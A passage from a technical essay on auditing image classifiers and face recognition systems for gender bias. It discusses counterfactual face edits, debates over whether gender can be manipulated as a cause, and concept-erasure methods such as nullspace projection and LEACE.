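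They applied this to photographs of people in 129 occupations. They made seven versions of each photograph, with gender running from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine). The training photographs covered only −1 to 1, so the versions outside that range exaggerate gender. They counted how often each label appeared at each step, divided that by its frequency at 0, and fitted a straight line to the results.

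| Label | Service | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Secretary | Google | −0.140 |
| Nurse | Google | −0.073 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Engineer | Google | 0.038 |
| Scientist | Clarifai | 0.070 |
| Scientist | IBM | 0.254 |

A slope of 0.254 means that each one-unit step towards masculine increased how often "scientist" appeared by about a quarter of its frequency on the neutral face. Most of the slopes follow familiar stereotypes, though IBM's labels "laborer" and "workman" were slightly more common on feminine faces.

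Hair and clothes stay fixed, so these slopes measure only the effect of gender cues in the facial skin and leave out any response a service has to features such as long hair. The edits can also produce unusual combinations, such as a feminine, beardless face pasted into a picture of someone with a man's haircut. Joo and Kärkkäinen show examples of their edits but report no ratings of how people saw them.

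### Gradual edits with a diffusion model

Newer image editors follow written instructions. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, published in 2026, use one to explain a classifier's output for a single photograph. Their editor is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step it estimates the noise in the current picture $z$ twice, once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

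$$\bar e = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,\big(e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\big).$$

Raising $s$ makes the picture follow the instruction more strongly. A second setting controls how closely it resembles the original photograph. Penzel and Denzler raise $s$ in small steps to get a series of pictures in which, for example, a person's hair gradually turns grey.

They run the classifier on each picture and average the absolute change in output from one picture to the next. This can reveal effects that a comparison of two pictures would miss. Suppose an age classifier's probability of "old" goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 as brown hair turns grey, then back to 0.5 and 0.2 as it turns platinum blond. The first and last pictures get the same output, even though it changed by 0.3 at every step. They also shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the original order gives an unusual average, because random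 fluctuations raise the average too.

They tested the method on classifiers that tell cats from dogs. Two were trained on photographs in which fur colour matched the species, and their label for a particular dog changed when the editor turned its fur from light to dark. The label from a third classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, stayed the same. But its average change per step was almost as large (0.0099, against 0.0109 and 0.0110), so the average alone doesn't show whether the final decision depends on the property.

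Penzel and Denzler edited hair colour in face images, not gender. They trained networks to classify CelebA faces as young or old and, after every round of training, tested how grey hair in one young person's photograph affected the output. In some networks the effect rose and fell sharply from round to round, even though they kept classifying the original photograph correctly. An audit of one saved version of a network may therefore not hold for a version saved slightly later.

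| | Attributes edited | What the method holds fixed | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Gender, skin tone, hair length | Predicted ratings of the other attributes | Five people rated each attribute of each face |
| Denton and colleagues | Age, makeup, facial hair and others | Smiling and labelled gender, by balancing the examples | Their own inspection |
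| Joo and Kärkkäinen | Gender and race | Everything outside the facial skin, plus smiling and age | Example pictures |
| Penzel and Denzler | Hair colour and non-face properties | Overall resemblance to the original | Their own inspection |

### How edits fail

The added beards and earrings are side effects of correlations in the generator's training photographs. A regression can use the ratings to adjust for beards, but not for attributes that nobody thought to rate. The researchers noticed the earrings only after they had collected the ratings.

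Sometimes the intended change doesn't happen. In one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' grids, raters saw a man where the generator was supposed to produce a woman. If the intended gender had counted as the truth, a classifier that agreed with the raters would have been marked wrong. The 2025 preprint of Penzel and Denzler's paper shows two similar failures. When they instructed the editor to change only the background, it mostly changed the animal in one picture and replaced the animal in another. They conclude that people still need to check the edits.

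Edited faces can also contain artefacts, such as smears or distorted details. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed faces that raters thought were probably fake, but they point out that a classifier can respond to flaws too subtle for people to notice. Human ratings are therefore better for confirming that an edit changed what it should than for checking that it changed nothing else.

### Edited faces for recognition systems

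A face recognition system compares two photographs, so testing its errors requires knowing whether both show the same person. Generated faces don't belong to anyone, so Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) relied on human judgments in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They generated 100 sets of six faces, one for each combination of two genders and three racial groups, and varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each face. They combined the resulting 10,200 pictures into 48,000 pairs. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person, and the researchers used a trimmed average of their answers as the correct answer.

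This study used a classifier's labels to find the directions for gender and race, unlike Balakrishnan and colleagues' earlier study. Raters then confirmed that the edited faces generally looked as intended.

Liang and colleagues report effects on both output and error. The output was the similarity that three recognition networks gave to pairs of different people, and it was clearly lower when the two faces came from different demographic groups than when they came from the same group. This suggests that the networks use whatever the edits for gender and race change. The lower similarity isn't a fault in itself, since a system should give different people a low similarity.

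They measured errors with the false match rate (the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person) and the false non-match rate (the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects). All three networks made the fewest errors on White faces. Differences by gender were less consistent. One network did especially badly on Black women, for example, but when age varied, all three did worst on Black men.

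These error rates depend on human judgement, and people tend to recognise faces from their own group better. Two pictures made from the same starting face may also have nearly identical hair, which could lead raters to think they show the same person. Liang and colleagues removed the hair and found similar trends.

### Balancing real photographs for hair

Many studies of real photographs have found that recognition systems make both kinds of error more often on women. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested whether hairstyles explain this, since women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, leaving less of the face visible. The researchers paired each photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man whose visible face area overlapped most with hers, and masked most of the area where women's photographs rarely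 show any face.

In police mugshots, the false non-match rate for women was then the same as for men or slightly lower. In a collection of Asian celebrities, it remained higher for women, but the gap shrank, and it shrank further when they balanced makeup too. The higher false match rate for women in the mugshots persisted. Albiero and colleagues found that the embeddings of different women lie closer together than those of different men, and speculate that face shape is the reason. This doesn't explain the false matches, because a false match just means that two people's embeddings are too close.

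Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, balanced hair more thoroughly. They removed photographs of people who were bald or had facial hair, and matched the rest so that the hair regions of each man and woman overlapped by at least 80%. They then compared the similarity scores of women and men. The table gives the gap between the two score distributions, in units of their spread, before and after balancing.

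| Network and photographs | Different people | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, Caucasian mugshots | 0.246 → 0.185 | 0.208 → 0.004 |
| ArcFace, African-American mugshots | 0.509 → 0.129 | 0.283 → 0.003 |
| ArcFace, university photographs | 0.224 → 0.061 | 0.228 → 0.000 |
| Gender-balanced training, Caucasian mugshots | 0.287 → 0.113 | 0.260 → 0.028 |
| Gender-balanced training, African-American mugshots | 0.410 → 0.085 | 0.375 → 0.042 |
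| Gender-balanced training, university photographs | 0.204 → 0.023 | 0.261 → 0.091 |

Most of the gap disappeared in every row except the first, where the scores for different people still differed considerably. The second network started with gaps of similar size even though it had been trained on equal numbers of men and women, so unequal training data can't fully explain them.

Balancing left few photographs, for example 684 of each gender for the Caucasian mugshots. To check whether the smaller samples could explain the results, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size without balancing them. For ArcFace and African-Americans, the average gap for different people in these subsets was 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance can't explain the drop to 0.129 after balancing. The results for the same person are much less certain because few people appear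 twice in the balanced sets. For ArcFace and the Caucasian mugshots, the random subsets gave an average gap of 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252, so the balanced value of 0.004 is weaker evidence than it seems that balancing closed the gap.

Balancing photographs means selecting men and women whose hair is already similar, rather than editing their hair, and these people may be unusual in other ways. The software that detected facial hair made the selection less predictable. In a check of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, it recognised only 32 as clean-shaven. Because the comparison holds hair fixed, it is also a poor measure of how many errors women encounter with the hairstyles they actually have.

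Part of the gap may have closed because the task became harder for men. The network rates two different men as less similar if only one has a beard, so removing bearded men removes some of the easiest pairs to tell apart. That could also explain why Bhatta and colleagues narrowed the gap for pairs of different people, while Albiero and colleagues, who didn't balance facial hair, found that women's false match rate stayed higher. According to *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024), differences in accuracy between bearded and clean-shaven faces persist even when the training data contain both in equal numbers.

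## Whether gender can be changed while all else stays fixed

Researchers have edited gender in portraits in different ways. Joo and Kärkkäinen changed only the facial skin, while the generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used also added beards and earrings. These edits may measure different effects, rather than the same effect more or less accurately, because some variables have no single effect to measure.

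*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives an invented example in which total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk becomes 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is 48%, so the same intervention could help or harm the patient. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is 61%, which differs from the risk after either intervention.

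A manipulation is ambiguous if choosing a value for the variable leaves the underlying causes undetermined. When two methods of reaching medium cholesterol have different effects, an accurate answer would give both effects, weight them by how likely each method is, or say that the effect can't be determined. A randomised trial gives only one number, which is misleading. If everyone in the trial takes the same drug, the results can't show that another drug would have had the opposite effect. Likewise, an experiment with a single face editor can't show whether another editor would have had a different effect.

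In their second example, the risk of heart disease at medium cholesterol is 30% however the doctor achieves that level, so setting cholesterol to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous.

The effect of changing a face's perceived gender may or may not depend on how we change it. In the toy network, suppose onlookers rate how feminine a face looks, and the rating is $s + l$, where $s$ is face shape and $l$ is hair length. We can raise the rating from 0 to 1 by changing the shape or by lengthening the hair. If the network computes $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, either edit raises the output by 0.5. If it computes $y = l$, changing the shape has no effect, while lengthening the hair raises the output by 1. An auditor has to try more than one edit to find out which kind of network she has.

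The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* discusses the same problem for the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring, since "manipulating being female" could mean several different things. For race, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) lists changing a person's appearance, changing how others see that person, and changing whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities, each of which is a different experiment. Specifying the intervention precisely would remove the ambiguity, but some critics think the intervention still couldn't isolate gender.

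### Berkeley admissions and modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to treating sex as a variable that can change while others stay fixed. They use "sex" to mean a social category, not just a physical trait. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It appeared overall because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

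Two invented departments reproduce these figures. One admits 50% of its applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men but only 50% of the women apply to the first, the overall rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.44 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35.$$

Pearl analyses the case with a causal diagram in which sex $S$ affects department choice $D$, and both affect admission $A$:

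$$D = f(S), \qquad A = g(S, D).$$

He treats the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination. With the two invented departments, the direct effect is zero and the total effect is nine percentage points. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument against this analysis has four steps:

1. Anyone who separates direct from indirect effects assumes modularity, which means that we could in principle change the mechanism behind one equation while the others kept working as before.
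2. Modularity treats sex as one thing and its supposed effects as others. If we cut the link between sex and department choice, sex has to remain what it was and keep affecting admission in the same way.
3. But many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. For example, part of being a woman in a society that sees mathematics as male is that people don't expect you to study it.
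4. Cutting the link therefore changes the category, and the "direct effect" we then calculate is no longer the effect of sex as it exists in our society.

The third step relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, not a cause of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that Mass and the Pope are likewise part of what it is to be Catholic. If every Catholic replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, modularity would require the category "Catholic" to keep its meaning and all its other effects. They compare this to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves something that isn't water.

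To support the view that sex is like being Catholic and not like having a certain shoe size, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discriminatory in the way that rejecting women is. That would change if earlobes came to shape people's education, careers and treatment by others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns that the diagram lists as separate effects of sex.

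The earlobe example is good evidence that these patterns explain why sex matters morally, but weaker evidence that they are part of sex. Poverty matters largely because of its effects on people, such as ill health, but those effects need not be part of its definition. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defence of their view of social categories to other work.

They also accept that individuals can depart from the pattern. For example, an experimenter can tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but doesn't attend Mass, then observe the decision. Editing one portrait is a change of this kind. It doesn't alter society's ideas about men and women or the network's weights, so the auditor can calculate the new output without assuming anything about how society would respond.

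If women's longer hair is part of gender, then the 0.5 we get from the toy network by holding hair fixed is the effect of face shape, and we would be wrong to call it the effect of gender.

### Choosing the comparison

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise related objections to counterfactual fairness, a popular test. A decision passes if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Their example is a woman called Nora who is refused a loan. It is fairly clear what it means to suppose that she earned $60,000 instead of $40,000, but much less clear what it means to suppose that she wasn't Latina.

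Kasirzadeh and Smart distinguish three views of race. Some people take race to be biological, sceptics deny that races exist, and constructivists hold that history and power created them. They argue that sceptics have nothing to vary, and that constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, so it arguably can't be varied apart from that purpose. This leaves the biological view, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They think similar arguments apply to gender, with some modifications.

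The constructivist option has been dismissed too quickly. Weinberger points out that the extra value of an authentic painting over a near-identical forgery is socially constructed, yet authenticity still affects the price. One could test this by listing a genuine painting as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer.

Their other objection is harder to answer. On a standard philosophical account, a counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible situations most similar to the actual one, but people can disagree about which similarities count. The toy network gives two reasonable candidates for the woman most similar to a given man:

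| | Man's output | Woman with the same hair | Woman with equally typical hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haired man (80% of men) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Long-haired man (20% of men) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Short hair is typical for these men and long hair is typical for these women, so in the last column the short-haired man's counterpart has long hair. The average change is 0.5 if we match people by hair length and 0.8 if we match them by how typical their hair length is for their gender. We could not determine which comparison is right by learning more about the network.

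Weinberger describes a test for gender discrimination, imagined earlier by Kohler-Hausmann, in which a man and a woman attend job interviews in the same dress. Matching the dress itself seems wrong, because wearing it is conventional for only one of them.

Kasirzadeh and Smart don't want researchers to give up counterfactuals altogether. They ask researchers to state, among other things, what they take the category to be, which similarities they preserve and why, and what harm their choices could do. Someone auditing a face network can also run the test with each kind of match and report both numbers.

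### Causes that nobody can change

Much of the older debate concerned the slogan "no causation without manipulation", from the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland. On this view, sex can't be a cause if no experiment could change someone's sex. Pearl complains in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that the slogan hardened into a dogma. Clark and Madelyn Glymour oppose the slogan in *Race and Sex Are Causes* (2014). In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann list them among the scholars who hold that practical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause. These scholars require only that we can imagine an intervention that sets the variable.

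This seems right, if incomplete. The Moon causes tides even though nobody can move it. If an employer turns down every woman who applies, the fact that no experimenter could have changed the applicants' sex would be a strange reason to deny that sex made a difference.

Saying that something is a cause is easier than saying how large its effect is. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a commentary that discusses *Race and Sex Are Causes* among other works, accepts calling sex or race a cause. It calls for more care with statements such as that a group would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease if its members had been of another race. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* withholds judgment about whether race is a cause, arguing that the conditions for causal inference often fail.

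Changing gender is feasible for a face classifier's input, since an image editor can make a portrait look more feminine in seconds. But "simply setting" gender to female doesn't specify whether the hair changes too. The Glymours' position therefore allows us to say that gender affects a classifier, but not how large the effect is.

### A bundle of elements

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements and studying one at a time. A researcher can expose people to a racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in some changeable element. In his lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), Wasow recommends studying elements that are part of race, strongly correlated with it and changeable. He calls this a partial solution. He also cites research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial categories did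 in Haiti, but less in Guatemala. Studying an element in one society may therefore reveal little about its importance in another.

This works well for faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that short-haired women were harder to classify than longer-haired women. That result holds whether or not hair is part of gender, because both groups are women. Similarly, we can report the effects of face shape and hair length on the toy network separately and leave others to decide which belongs to gender.

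The separate effects may not add up, though. Suppose the network computes

$$y = s \times l.$$

For an image of a short-haired man, changing only the face shape or only the hair leaves the network's output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. An auditor who tested one element at a time on such men would wrongly conclude that the network ignores gender, because it responds to the combination. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no elements takes 1,024 versions of each face.

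Weinberger also objects that Sen and Wasow don't explain what makes something part of the bundle. Suppose the women in a collection of portraits mostly stand in front of lighter backgrounds, and a network trained on the collection learns to use the background. Few people would call a light background an element of gender, yet the network may use it the same way it uses long hair. Whether to include the background in the test depends on whether the auditor wants to study gender as people understand it or everything the network associates with gender.

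### Changing what the observer sees

An experimenter can change what someone else perceives about a person instead of changing the person. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this solves two problems. Greiner (2007) set out both problems in a talk, *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*. Experimenters can manipulate perceptions, and perceptions don't have to date from birth. The timing matters because almost everything about a person comes after birth and so could be an effect of sex or race. If we start from the moment an employer first sees a name, the applicant's qualifications already exist and we can hold them fixed. Greiner claimed only that this works for some civil rights concerns, not all.

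Weinberger develops the idea using an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers CVs with stereotypically black or white names and found that the names affected callbacks. Because the names matter only as signals of race, the researchers left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but which people in their survey didn't perceive that way.

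Suppose a category $C$ influences an outcome $Y$ through a signal $S$, which is $s$ for people in group $c$ and $s'$ for people in group $c'$. We change $s$ to $s'$ and measure $Y$. If $C$ is an applicant's race, for example, the race stays the same, but the signal takes the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been different.

This approach works better for a face network than for an employer, because the network receives only the signal, here the pixels. If we knew exactly how the pixels would differ for a person of another gender, we could find the whole effect by running the network on the changed picture.

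It is hard to know what the new picture should contain. On a CV, the name can be the only signal of gender. At the other extreme, Weinberger discusses a play that restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with a male actor as Hillary Clinton and a female actor as Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't necessarily show that Clinton's gender hadn't counted against her, because people interpret a smile differently depending on who is smiling. Perhaps the male Clinton should have smiled less. But if every gesture with a gendered meaning has to change, it is hard to say what should stay the same. Weinberger concludes that when the list of signals is open-ended, the claim that gender caused the reaction has no clear causal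 interpretation.

Portraits are somewhere in between. They contain no speech or movement, but they do contain smiles, and researchers disagree about how to treat those. Denton and colleagues tried to keep smiling separate from the attributes they edited, whereas Bjøru and colleagues' causal model has an arrow from gender to smiling. Joo and Kärkkäinen's edits come closest to swapping a name on a CV, but the original hair and clothes can still reveal gender. Weinberger mentions the same weakness for CVs, where a new name achieves little if the applicant's neighbourhood or college still reveals their race.

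Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether observers perceive the same action when only the appearance of the person doing it changes. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where an anthropologist shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips. Her movements are always the same, but she appears either with a pointed hat and warts or without them. People see a witch casting a spell when she has them and a woman talking to herself when she doesn't.

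Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this argument to Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), who developed a causal framework for studying discrimination and found that prosecutors charged black and white people at similar rates when their files were alike in the charges, number of earlier arrests and so on. A prosecutor who believes that black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a black defendant. Two defendants with the same record would then differ in how surprising that record is to the prosecutor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that similar charging rates are evidence against discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally, which is a moral assumption.

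This objection matters less for a network, because we can run the network on every combination of features, whereas we can't find out how a prosecutor would have read every possible file. The toy network's outputs for the four combinations of face shape and hair length describe its behaviour completely, including any way the effect of hair length depends on face shape. The auditor still has to choose which of the four outputs to compare.

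### Questions about the model and questions about discrimination

An auditor can still ask how a network's output changes when a particular editor makes the facial skin more feminine but leaves the hair unchanged, when it changes only the hair, or when it changes both. These questions have definite answers if she specifies the edit and the photographs. Following Spirtes and Scheines, she can also report the range of results across several reasonable edits. If the range is narrow, it matters little in practice which features count as part of gender. If no combination of gender cues changes the output for any face, the network doesn't use those cues, however gender is defined.

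Whether the network discriminates is a separate question. Weinberger discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. If he had been a woman married to a man, he would have kept his job, so this looks like sex discrimination. If he had been a woman married to a woman, he would still have been fired, so it looks like discrimination by sexual orientation instead. We already know what the employer would do in both cases, so more experiments wouldn't help us choose between the comparisons. The choice depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects sex.

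The same goes for comparing a face recognition system's errors on women and men with matching hair. The comparison can help an engineer find the source of the errors, but a woman whom the system keeps rejecting would take little comfort in learning that it would also reject a man with her haircut. Similarly, in the Berkeley case, finding that gender had no direct effect on admission would not settle whether it was fair that the departments women favoured had fewer places per applicant.

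Weinberger nevertheless thinks giving up causal tests would cripple discrimination law. If an employer would have rejected an applicant whatever their race, that undermines the applicant's claim of racial discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible either, but in their 2024 paper they want researchers to defend a theory of what the category is and what treatment would be just. Weinberger accepts something similar when he says that ignoring the effect race has on hiring through qualifications is a normative assumption. They disagree about how often a causal test is useful, but both views require deciding which differences between applicants may count before the test can show whether the treatment was fair.

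## Removing gender from hidden representations

An auditor can try deleting the information about gender from a network's activations, a change researchers call concept erasure. She then doesn't have to decide what a face would look like if its gender were different. She runs a photograph through the first layers of the network, changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict gender from them, and runs the remaining layers as usual. If the output hardly changes, the network apparently wasn't relying on gender at that point.

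Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this experiment to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT relies on when it predicts words. They erased one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word predictions, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any change to the activations can lower accuracy, so they added two controls. The first removes an equal number of randomly chosen directions. The second supplies the erased property as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure must have removed something else too.

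Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible to it, which makes this an easy task.)

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions | After giving the property back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
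| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe identified where phrases start with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did no harm. BERT encodes it but doesn't use it at this layer, though earlier layers may. There is good evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech, because erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions, and restoring it repaired the damage.

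The result for grammatical role is much harder to interpret. The erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Restoring grammatical role recovered only part of the accuracy, so the erasure had also destroyed other information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, erasing grammatical role and removing random directions each reduced accuracy to 4.7%, so the comparison gave no evidence that BERT uses grammatical role.

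Amnesic probing measures how much a model's performance depends on a property, but not in which direction. If erasing gender changed a hiring model's scores, we would still have to find out whether the model had favoured men or women.

### Choosing what to remove

Elazar and colleagues erased properties with iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For gender, it works as follows:

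1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations $h$. Its weights form a direction $w$.
2. Remove the part of every $h$ that lies along $w$, by replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for everyone. (The vectors for which this sum is zero form the classifier's nullspace.)
3. Train a new classifier on the changed activations and remove its direction too.
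4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of nullspace projection on word embeddings and concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, along the difference between the average male and average female activations. The number of rounds therefore reflects the method more than how the network encodes gender. The classifiers in nullspace projection were support vector machines, whose weights depend mostly on the examples near the boundary between the groups. After a projection along those weights, the group averages can still differ, and the next classifier can use that difference to predict gender.

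Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that activations are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average activations. Linear guardedness means that, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that does not use the activations and gives everyone the same prediction. The usual training losses are convex.

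One half of the proof assumes that women and men have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score at that group's average activations, so both groups have the same average score. With a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can't reduce the expected loss, so the classifier does at least as well by giving everyone that average.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE (short for "least-squares concept erasure") is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then projects out the direction that separates the groups, and finally reverses the rescaling. When the label has two values, the result is easy to compare with mean projection. Let $d$ be the difference between the group averages, $\mu$ the average over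 everyone, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. Then:

$$\text{mean projection:} \quad h - \frac{d \cdot h}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

$$\text{LEACE:} \quad h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\,d$$

Both methods subtract a multiple of $d$ from the activations. They calculate the multiple differently, so they have different effects on the other information the activations encode.

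### Removal in the toy network

In the toy network, where $y = 0.5s + 0.5l$, the gap between women's and men's average outputs is 0.8. The simplest way to try to remove gender is to set the face-shape unit $s$ to zero. The output becomes $0.5l$, which averages 0.4 for women and 0.1 for men. The remaining gap of 0.3 comes from hair.

For mean projection, $d$ is $(1, 0.6)$, as in the TCAV example. The output becomes

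$$0.5s + 0.5l - \frac{0.8}{1.36}(s + 0.6l) \approx 0.15l - 0.09s.$$

The gap is now zero, since $0.15 \times 0.6 - 0.09 = 0$. But the effect of hair has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.15, and the effect of a female-typical face shape from 0.5 to about −0.09. A woman now gets a lower score than a man with the same hair.

Nullspace projection first removes $s$, which separates the groups perfectly. Hair length, $l$, still predicts gender with 80% accuracy, so the next round removes it too. The output is then the same for everyone.

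With equal numbers of men and women, LEACE sets $s$ to 0.5 for everyone, lowers $l$ by 0.3 for women and raises it by 0.3 for men. The output becomes $0.5l - 0.3s + 0.4$. The table shows the gender gap in the output and how much the output changes when only hair length or only face shape changes in the photograph.

| Method | Gender gap | Effect of hair | Effect of face shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
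| Setting $s$ to zero | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nullspace projection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | 0 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

LEACE fully preserves the effect of hair, but to close the gap it has to offset women's longer hair with a penalty for their face shape. Nullspace projection avoids this penalty by removing the information about hair. The last three methods all prevent linear classifiers from detecting gender, but each produces a different network.

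Removal can also make a network look as if it used something that it ignored. If the output is $y = l$, the gender gap is 0.6 and face shape has no effect, so setting $s$ to zero correctly changes nothing. Mean projection closes the gap, so an auditor might conclude that the network had been using gender, which is true only if hair counts as part of gender. The projection also changes the output to about $0.74l - 0.44s$, so the edited network responds to face shape even though the original didn't.

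### Traces that remain

In the toy network, LEACE prevents the usual linear classifiers from detecting gender, but the representation still contains all the information about it. After the edit, women's hair values are 0.7 or −0.3 and men's are 1.3 or 0.3, so anyone who knows these four values can tell every woman from every man.

Even the simple rule of labelling everyone above 0.5 as female is correct for 80% of people, the long-haired women and short-haired men. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and the error rate isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes, for measures of how well a score ranks people, that a linear score can be informative even when the group averages are equal.

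Gender can also remain detectable within a subgroup. Among the long-haired people in the toy network, all the women are at 0.7 and all the men are at 1.3. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier might fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but still succeed among the nurses. In their occupation experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

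Real embeddings keep a lot of non-linear information too. A linear classifier separated Ravfogel and colleagues' male-associated and female-associated words perfectly before nullspace projection and with 49.3% accuracy afterwards, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got 81.6% with a neural network after mean projection. Removing obvious gender cues from the input doesn't remove all the gender information either. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) report that a language model trained on short biographies without words such as "he" and "her" could still predict the person's gender with over 90% accuracy.

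How much these traces matter depends on the layers after the edit. Belrose and colleagues argue that a network can't use a concept that no classifier of a certain type can predict, as long as classifiers of that type are flexible enough compared with the rest of the network. Linear guardedness may therefore be enough just before a linear output layer, but if the edit is made earlier, later layers could recover gender from the non-linear traces. Belrose and colleagues therefore also propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn.

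After computing embeddings, a face recognition system only compares them, using $a \cdot b$ for two embeddings $a$ and $b$. For pairs of different people, the average of $a \cdot b$ depends only on the average embeddings of their groups. Once linear removal makes those equal, two women are on average as similar as two men, or as a woman and a man (ignoring the rescaling of each embedding to length 1). But false matches come from the rare pairs with unusually similar embeddings, and linear removal doesn't equalise how often those occur.

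### Adversarial removal from face embeddings

Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Gender-Neutral Face Descriptors for Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition*, removed gender from face embeddings by training networks against each other. Their method, AGENDA, leaves the original recognition network alone and adds a small network $M$, which turns its 512-number embedding into a new one with 256 numbers. Training has four stages:

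1. Train $M$, together with a classifier that reads its output, to recognise people.
2. Freeze $M$ and train one or more small neural networks to predict gender from its output.
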